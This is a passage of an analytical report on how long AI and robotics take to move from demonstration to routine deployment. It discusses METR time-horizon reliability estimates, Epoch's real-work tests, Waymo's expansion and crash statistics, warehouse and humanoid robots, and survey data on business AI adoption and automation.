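For a model with a 27-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to 23 minutes. With k = 0.6, the limit is about a minute and a half.

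Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the results about equally well, so the data can't show which is closer to the truth. But Ord points out that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing between them would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 short tasks if failures are as rare as one in 10,000. METR's whole set had about 230 tasks in March 2026. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

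Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the models failed at a constant rate per minute, the longer tasks should have been much harder. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

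The speed of improvement seems better established than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a reliable estimate of past growth isn't enough to predict future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four models of growth fit METR's earlier results equally well and then diverge sharply.

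If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the wait from 50% to 99% reliability will therefore probably be longer than 22 months, and three years is plausible. Faster doubling would shorten all the waits in proportion.

### Can a firm tell which tasks will fail?

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

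This pattern could explain part of Hamilton's result. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even when the rate within each task is constant, because the riskier tasks fail early.

A firm that knows where a system makes mistakes can leave some of its work unchecked even when its average accuracy is too low. Suppose the invoice system gets 99.99% of invoices from regular suppliers right but only 95% of those from new ones, and the office receives equal numbers of each. The average is 97.5%, below the 99% threshold, and leaving every invoice unchecked would lose about $3 per invoice. If the office knows that most mistakes occur on new suppliers' invoices, it can check only those and gain $1.98 on each invoice from a regular supplier.

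*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), studies users who lack that knowledge. In Gans's model, an AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the ones in between, and users can't see where the gaps are. Gans compares the system to a bridge made of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A test that gives every span equal weight makes the bridge look safer than it is for the people who cross it.

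Better models can fail less often and still fail unpredictably, because every gap in their abilities can shrink while most tasks still fall in the larger gaps. Gans finds that users can gain from a system that would be too risky to trust everywhere if it gives them a good indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Without that indication, they have to learn its weak spots from experience, which is slow when the tasks vary in many ways.

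### How do models do on real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs have none of these features, and METR has found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. The group then built a larger test, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Models must find background information and use tools, and their work is held to the same standards as that of Epoch's staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top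 scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

In the November results reported by Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

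A model can earn a high average mark without passing a single task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 82%, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the requirements are independent, which real ones aren't, but it shows why the last few marks matter so much to an employer. Those marks also determine how much checking and repair a person has to do. Epoch's evidence comes from one small organisation with demanding standards, so other employers might accept work that it rejected.

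The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance projects such as design, video and data work. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so that score is a baseline for measuring progress and a poor guide to current models' abilities.

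In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research work. A benchmark-based estimate put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Matching the estimates to the models each company had used reduced the gaps to factors of 33 and 41.

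If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that those horizons are growing more slowly and that the gap is widening. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The benchmark figure is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to treat the waits calculated from METR's data as minimums for messy work.

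### People make mistakes too

The formula 1 − s/L compares the machine with a worker who never fails. METR's analysis mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If a person succeeds with probability q and mistakes by people and machines cost the same, unchecked automation pays when

p > q − s/L

Suppose the clerk gets 99.5% of invoices right. The machine's accuracy threshold then falls from 99% to 98.5% when a mistake costs $200, and from 99.99% to 99.49% when it costs $20,000. At $20,000 per mistake, the machine can fail about 50 times as often as under the first formula.

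People also fail often on long tasks. In METR's original data, human testers succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the testers were new to the projects and METR had asked them to work as quickly as possible, so they were probably less reliable than experienced employees.

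Mistakes by people and machines may not cost the same, either. A clerk who pays the wrong company may realise it the next morning, but a flawed AI system can make the same mistake on every invoice of a certain kind until someone notices, which raises L. Offices also have procedures for catching the mistakes clerks usually make, and an AI system may make different ones.

Many tasks have a low reliability threshold because mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer can run automatic tests on an AI agent's code and have the agent try again if they fail. An agent that succeeds half the time then needs two attempts on average, which may still cost far less than the programmer's time. *Agent economics*, an analysis of what AI agents cost per success, argues that retrying becomes too expensive on long tasks. If the agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, then a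 task four times as long as those it completes half the time takes 16 attempts on average. Each attempt also takes longer, while the cost of a person doing the work grows only in proportion to the task's length.

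## What do self-driving cars and learning robots show about the step from demonstration to service?

A self-driving car can't undo hitting someone the way an AI agent can rewrite bad code. Self-driving cars first finished a long race in 2005, and a driverless taxi service opened to the public 15 years later, in 2020, in part of one city. In autumn 2026 its operator, Waymo, had about 4,000 cars in 14 American cities. Mistakes are less serious for robots that handle boxes and car parts, but most of the new ones are at an earlier stage of deployment than Waymo's cars.

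### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a car that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert. The best entry covered a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five cars finished a similar course. For the 2007 race DARPA built a mock town on a closed air base, with other cars but no pedestrians, and six teams finished.

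Google began its self-driving project, later renamed Waymo, in 2009. Its public driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First DARPA race, no finishers | March 2004 | – |
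| Five cars finish a desert course | October 2005 | 1.6 |
| Six cars finish the mock-town course | November 2007 | 2.1 |
| Google starts its project | 2009 | 1 to 2 |
| A blind passenger rides alone on public roads in Austin | October 2015 | 6 to 7 |
| Paid rides in Phoenix, usually with a safety driver | December 2018 | 3.2 |
| Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | 1.8 |
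| 10,000 rides a week | May 2023 | 2.6 |
| 250,000 rides a week | April 2025 | 1.9 |
| About 4,000 cars | October 2026 | 1.5 |

The length of the lag depends on the starting event, as it did for the telephone switch. The 2007 cars had never driven among pedestrians, so they had not yet done a taxi driver's job. The 2015 ride carried a passenger on real streets, so it is a better candidate for the first credible demonstration. Public service began five years later. But one successful ride can't show that a car is safe, and Google's engineers had no way to show that at the time.

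Self-driving cars are still far from routine use in any large share of driving. Waymo's cars now cover about 200 million driverless miles a year, compared with the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive, or about one mile in 16,000. Taxi rides would be a fairer comparison, since Waymo doesn't sell cars to households, but its national share would be small by that measure too.

### How many rides?

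The most reliable count of Waymo's rides comes from California, because the company has to report them to the state's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the September 2026 total at 1,528,823, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier.

Waymo's national ride total is partly a guess. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If the rest of a 4,000-car fleet were as busy as those 2,100, Waymo would have given roughly 680,000 rides a week in September. Herger's headline suggests 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week. For that to be right, each car outside California would need to give almost twice as many rides as each car in California, which seems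 unlikely in cities where the service is new.

Growth has slowed considerably by either figure. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports 10,000 weekly rides in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, so rides doubled every five months. The increase from 250,000 to 680,000 over the next 17 months implies a doubling time of about a year.

### The forecasts

Companies and commentators repeatedly expected all this sooner.

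| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride within five years | Volunteers in Phoenix rode with a safety driver from 2017. The public got driverless rides in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars of all types in October 2026 |
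| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with a supervisor in each car |
| eWeek, 2025: a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | Probably under a million in September 2026 |

These forecasts are well-known misses, so they overstate how wrong forecasters were on average. They also went wrong in different ways. Brin was off by about three years on driverless rides but arguably right about rides with a safety driver. Waymo had a car that could drive itself in 2018 but misjudged how fast it could build a business around it. eWeek extrapolated a growth rate that held only while the service was small.

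Waymo is again aiming for a fleet of 20,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Meeting the first target would mean doubling the fleet in a little over two months.

### Why does it take so long to prove that a car is safe?

Human drivers rarely kill anyone, so a tester has to watch a great deal of driving to show that a machine does so less often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how much. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the number of miles needed for confidence C that the fleet is at least as safe as people is

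n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, the required mileage is ln(0.05), which is −2.996, divided by the logarithm of R. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so its logarithm is almost exactly −0.0000000109, and the result is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. The requirement rises steeply if testers want to measure the death rate or show that the car is modestly safer than human drivers. It is far lower for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

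| What the testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, mostly with someone ready to take over. That was too few miles to establish even their injury rate.

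If a car is much safer than human drivers, testing can show it sooner. Suppose a car's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, and the test allows at most two deaths in 580 million miles. That car would have about an 87% chance of passing, while a car no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance. At its 2026 pace, Waymo could drive 580 million miles in three years, but it would need 55 years to drive 11 billion.

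Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about a car's safety before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody builds such a car without taking precautions, and that test miles should add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Its author's research group reworked the problem on that basis and still found strong claims hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how much confidence is justified before testing.

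Waymo opened to the public in 2020 without waiting for statistical proof of safety. Before removing the driver, it relied on simulation, supervised driving and a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. It announced its first million driverless miles only in February 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in that distance serious enough for a police report. The need for miles delayed expansion more than it delayed the first service, because only a service could supply those miles. In 2026, Waymo took less than two days to drive a million driverless miles.

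### What do the crash records show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, 50 million of them since March. Waymo compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Multiplying out its rates gives these approximate counts:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from people | Waymo | Reduction |
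|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require and human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look worse in the comparison.

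Injury crash rates vary much more between cities for human drivers than for Waymo. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of where its cars drive better. By crash type, Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for rear-end collisions, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

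Waymo's staff produced these results, so the independent check by IIHS matters. IIHS researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own injury result. In San Francisco, it had only 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it had 4% more.

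Neither comparison covers all driving. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its five areas get almost no snow. The human average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Deaths are still too few to compare with confidence. Waymo's total is just short of 275 million miles, but the 275-million-mile threshold applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and driverless Waymo cars have been in some. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Crash counts that ignore fault include cases like this.

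A ride can also go wrong without a crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that preventing crashes and keeping passengers safe are separate jobs. A human driver does some of the work of keeping passengers safe without anyone having written it down.

### What was left to do once the cars could drive?

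After demonstrating that its cars could drive themselves, Waymo still had to run a taxi company. Before it opens in a city, it maps the streets, tests with a specialist in the driver's seat, and finds depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars. It also needs people to help when a car gets stuck.

Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California between July and September 2026, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile, one stop every 206 miles, was unchanged from the previous quarter. The stops may require little labour. If each took two minutes, an average of two or three people would be busy at any moment, though Waymo would need several times as many to cover shifts and busy hours. This kind of supervision is cheap because the car detects when it needs help and can usually wait safely.

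Empty driving looks more expensive. In the same three months, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Rides fell by 3% while total miles rose by 18%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that a break in freeway service may have left cars badly spread out. Waymo resumed freeway service at the end of July after a break of more than two months. Average weekly rides were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, then jumped in September.

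Robotaxi companies can wait a long time for permission to operate and then lose it quickly. In August 2026 California's regulator approved Waymo's application to expand from five counties to 18, and Waymo has said it will fill in the area gradually. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. GM stopped funding the service about a year later. Because a driving failure can end the whole business, the cars have to be far more reliable than the damage from one crash would justify.

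Waymo did not offer its newer Ojai van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles until August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Its Hyundai cars were still driving with a specialist on board in July, because a system that works in one vehicle has to be tested again in another. At an assumed $100,000 each, the 16,000 extra cars in the 2027 plan would cost $1.6 billion, not counting depots or chargers. According to Stumpf, Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September to pay for expansion.

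### Did the second city come faster than the first?

Waymo's second city, San Francisco, followed two years after Phoenix, and the next two took about a year each. Waymo then added ten more cities in less than two years, bringing the total to 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The stages within each launch have shortened too. Waymo usually begins with its own employees, then admits people from a waiting list, then opens to everyone. In San Francisco, it took more than two years to go from driverless rides for employees to a service anyone could use. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo admitted its first public riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone six months later, in August. On July 8, 2026, it said it would soon start driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. It began admitting the public in all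 three cities eight weeks later, at the start of September.

These intervals leave out the mapping and supervised testing that came before them, so the full time per city is longer. The new services are also small. By Herger's figures, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had nearly three-quarters of the cars, while Denver and San Antonio had a few dozen each. Dallas had about 100 cars in a 50-square-mile area. But a service can expand its area quickly once it is running. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

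Most of the delay therefore came from making the system good enough and learning to operate it, which Waymo did once, in Phoenix and San Francisco. It can use the same driving software in every city, but each new city also requires cars, maps, depots and permission.

### Robots that learn to pick

Most of the world's 5 million factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Learning robots use neural networks trained on many examples to work out how to grasp an object they haven't handled before. Online shops want these robots for picking, which means taking the right item from a shelf or bin of different ones.

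Amazon ran public contests to encourage robotic picking. In 2016 the winning robot, from Delft in the Netherlands, picked about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, and failed on roughly one attempt in six. In November 2022 Amazon introduced Sparrow, an arm that could handle about 65% of the products it stocked. In May 2025 it introduced Vulcan, which has a sense of touch and could handle about 75% of them at a speed comparable to that of Amazon's workers. Vulcan was then working in one warehouse in Washington State and one in Germany, and signalled for a person to take over items it couldn't manage.

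It took nine years to go from the Delft robot to one that could do most of the job in a couple of buildings. Amazon had about a million robots by mid-2025, but most carried shelves or packages, and people still did most of the picking. Moving a shelf across a flat floor is a much more uniform task than picking items from the shelf.

Reliability is much easier to prove in picking than in driving. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a robot needs about 3,000 picks in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 picks. This takes five hours at 600 picks an hour. Picking also requires less reliability. If a pick saves 5 cents and a dropped item costs 50 cents to put right, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time breaks even. A robotaxi has to do at least as well as a human driver, who at Waymo's benchmark rate has an injury crash about once in 62,000 rides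 of average length.

Picking robots did not spread long before robotaxis, which suggests that other obstacles matter more than proof. A picking robot competes with a worker who is fast, earns a low hourly wage and can handle every product in the building. If the robot can handle only 75% of the products, the warehouse still needs people at the same shelves and has to divide the work between them and the robot.

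### Humanoids

Humanoid robots have two arms and usually two legs so that they can work in places designed for people. The public evidence about them is of three very different kinds.

Staged demonstrations are the weakest evidence of what robots can do. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests, but people operated them remotely for part of the evening. A video of a robot folding a shirt can leave out how many attempts it took and whether a person was controlling the robot.

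Pilots in working factories provide better evidence, though the numbers are still small. In November 2025 Figure, a Californian company, reported on 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where its robots lifted sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. Figure's target was three parts every 84 seconds, or 129 an hour, so the robots spent much of their time waiting or working below that pace. Figure also aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly, but at 72 parts an hour, a 99% rate would still leave about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. Its target for human interventions was zero per shift, but it didn't publish how often people had to step in.

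The pilot appeared smaller in outside reporting than in Figure's early descriptions. In April 2025 *Fortune* reported that, according to BMW, one robot at a time was doing a single task, although Figure's chief executive had spoken of a fleet.

Agility Robotics has come closer to routine work. Since June 2024, its Digit robots have carried plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia for GXO, a logistics company that pays for them as a service. By November 2025 they had moved 100,000 bins, or about 280 per working day. A person moving one bin every 30 seconds could do a day's worth in under two and a half hours. Still, GXO has kept paying for the robots for more than a year when it could have stopped, which is stronger evidence of their usefulness than a demonstration video.

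Shipments have grown faster than useful work. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that makers had shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them Chinese. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows. UBTech, a Chinese maker that sells to factories, told the *Financial Times* the same month that its robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people at jobs such as stacking boxes. A robot 40% as productive as a person would have to work 20 hours to match an eight-hour shift, so it could pay for itself only if it ran nearly all day and needed little attention.

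### What carries over from cars to robots?

Learning robots, like self-driving cars, face a gap between doing a task once and doing it all day, and they also benefit from being able to ask for help. A robot that recognises a bad grasp and calls a person can start work long before it is fully reliable, as Waymo's cars did. Waymo also missed its 2018 fleet plan even though its cars could drive, which is a reason for caution about humanoid makers' production targets.

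A picking arm behind a fence mostly avoids the long wait for proof of safety that self-driving cars face. A warehouse owner can test it in a week, needs no permit from a state regulator and can accept a few dropped boxes. A humanoid walking among workers is a harder case. A car can usually stop when its software can't handle a situation, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone.

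Expanding to a second site may also be harder for robot makers than expanding to a second city was for Waymo. Streets in Dallas and Phoenix follow similar rules, and Waymo runs the whole service itself, so a passenger needs only an app. A robot maker has to fit its machine to each customer's shelves, products and software, and persuade each customer to reorganise the work around it. Better learning should reduce the engineering needed at each site, because the robot could adapt to changes such as a new bin. The staff time needed for the tenth warehouse, compared with the first, would be a better indicator of the lag than the number of robots shipped.

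## How far has current AI spread, and how much of it is automation?

According to the Census Bureau, about a quarter of American businesses used AI in autumn 2026. In the bureau's most detailed survey, from the previous winter, two-thirds of firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks, and very few had cut jobs because of it. Using a chatbot requires no new vehicles or depots, so people can start long before their employer reorganises work around it.

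### How many businesses and workers use AI?

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*), and by September 2025 about 10% did. The bureau then widened the question to cover the use of AI in any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

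After an executive order in autumn 2026, the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and adding that this was the new name for AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have made little difference overall.

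Large firms still use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages of six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% in each size group below 50 employees.

Businesses have predicted their own AI use fairly well. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20 to 23% of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share passed 20% in May and reached 25% by early November.

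Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. Allen uses a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites another American survey, which showed a rise from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

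Surveys of executives give higher figures still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's figures with those from McKinsey, a consulting firm, and Ramp, a business payments company.

| Who was counted | What counted as use | Date | Share |
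|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| US workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | Early 2026 | 69% |
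| US labour force (Survey of Business Uncertainty, in Allen) | Working at a firm that uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Respondents in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Mid-2026 | Almost 90% |

### Why do the estimates range from 25% to 90%?

Differences in firm size explain only about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% at the end of 2025 and the 78% in the executive survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's survey responses by employment and gets 32%.

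Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answered and what they counted as use. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may count substantial uses but not an employee occasionally asking a chatbot a question. About a tenth of these firms answered that they did not know. Senior executives, however, may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

The private figures cover unusual groups of businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only businesses whose payments Ramp can see. The Census Bureau's figure for the same month was about 24%. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, each of which counts as using AI if a single department does.

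Most of these measures also count light use. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. A Gallup survey in mid-2025 found that only 8% of workers used AI daily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

The Census Bureau's figures are the most useful for measuring deployment lag because they come from regular surveys of a representative sample of workplaces. They probably understate the share of firms where anyone uses AI. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees had started before their employers did.

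### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

Generative AI has spread faster among American adults than personal computers or the internet did, according to Bengio and colleagues. They rely on Bick, Blandin and Deming, who compared national surveys taken at similar times after each technology's first mass-market product. About 39% of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers about 20% after three.

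At work, generative AI has spread only about as fast as the personal computer did, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming. Early computers cost thousands of dollars per desk, while a chatbot often costs nothing to try and runs on equipment that people already own. Price was therefore probably not the main thing holding back AI use at work.

The rise in AI use from 17.3% to 24.6% of American businesses in less than a year implies a logistic speed b of about 0.5, if the ceiling is 100%. That is four times the speed estimated earlier for robots in German plants. If AI kept spreading at this rate, half of American businesses would use it by about the end of 2028, and going from 10% to 90% would take about nine years. This fit has the same weaknesses as the one for robots. It also counts any use of AI, while a plant that buys a robot has usually handed a task over to it.

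### How much of the use is automation?

In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 66% of the firms using AI used it only to augment workers' tasks, so at most 34% had AI take over any task. Since 18% of firms were using AI at the time, at most about 6% of all American businesses had AI take over a task.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes more detailed data on how people divide work with Claude. Its Economic Index sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little input, such as "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning, working through a task with Claude or asking for feedback.

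In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude, was automation. On the Claude.ai website, the share was about half. In January 2026 it reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on the website, while automation still dominated in the programming interface. Better models had therefore not produced a steady shift towards automation among chatbot users.

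Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares chat and a similar product, Cowork, with Claude Code, a tool in which the model can edit files and run programs. When people wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much users left to Claude's judgment, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for.

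Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among sessions using the same mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Some of the lag between capability and automation may therefore come from the time it takes to build a product that lets a model do a whole task. But people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate, in which case the product itself would explain less of the difference.

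"Automation" in the index describes how a person gives Claude a task, not what happens to the result. A lawyer who asks for a contract in one message and then checks every line counts as automating, although much of the labour remains. The data also cover only one company's customers, and they measure shares of conversations rather than shares of work. Coding made up 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, far more than its share of jobs.

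The official surveys have the opposite weakness. They represent businesses in general, but when a firm reports using AI in accounting, readers can't tell whether an accountant checks each entry. So neither kind of data can show how much work AI does unchecked.

### Has AI changed employment yet?

Few businesses report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey between November 2025 and February 2026, AI had increased employment over the previous six months in 2.3% of responses, reduced it in 2.0%, and made no difference in 95.7%. Tabarrok notes that the responses were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three.

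Denmark provides a stricter test because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, including software development, teaching and accounting. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and workers who did not.

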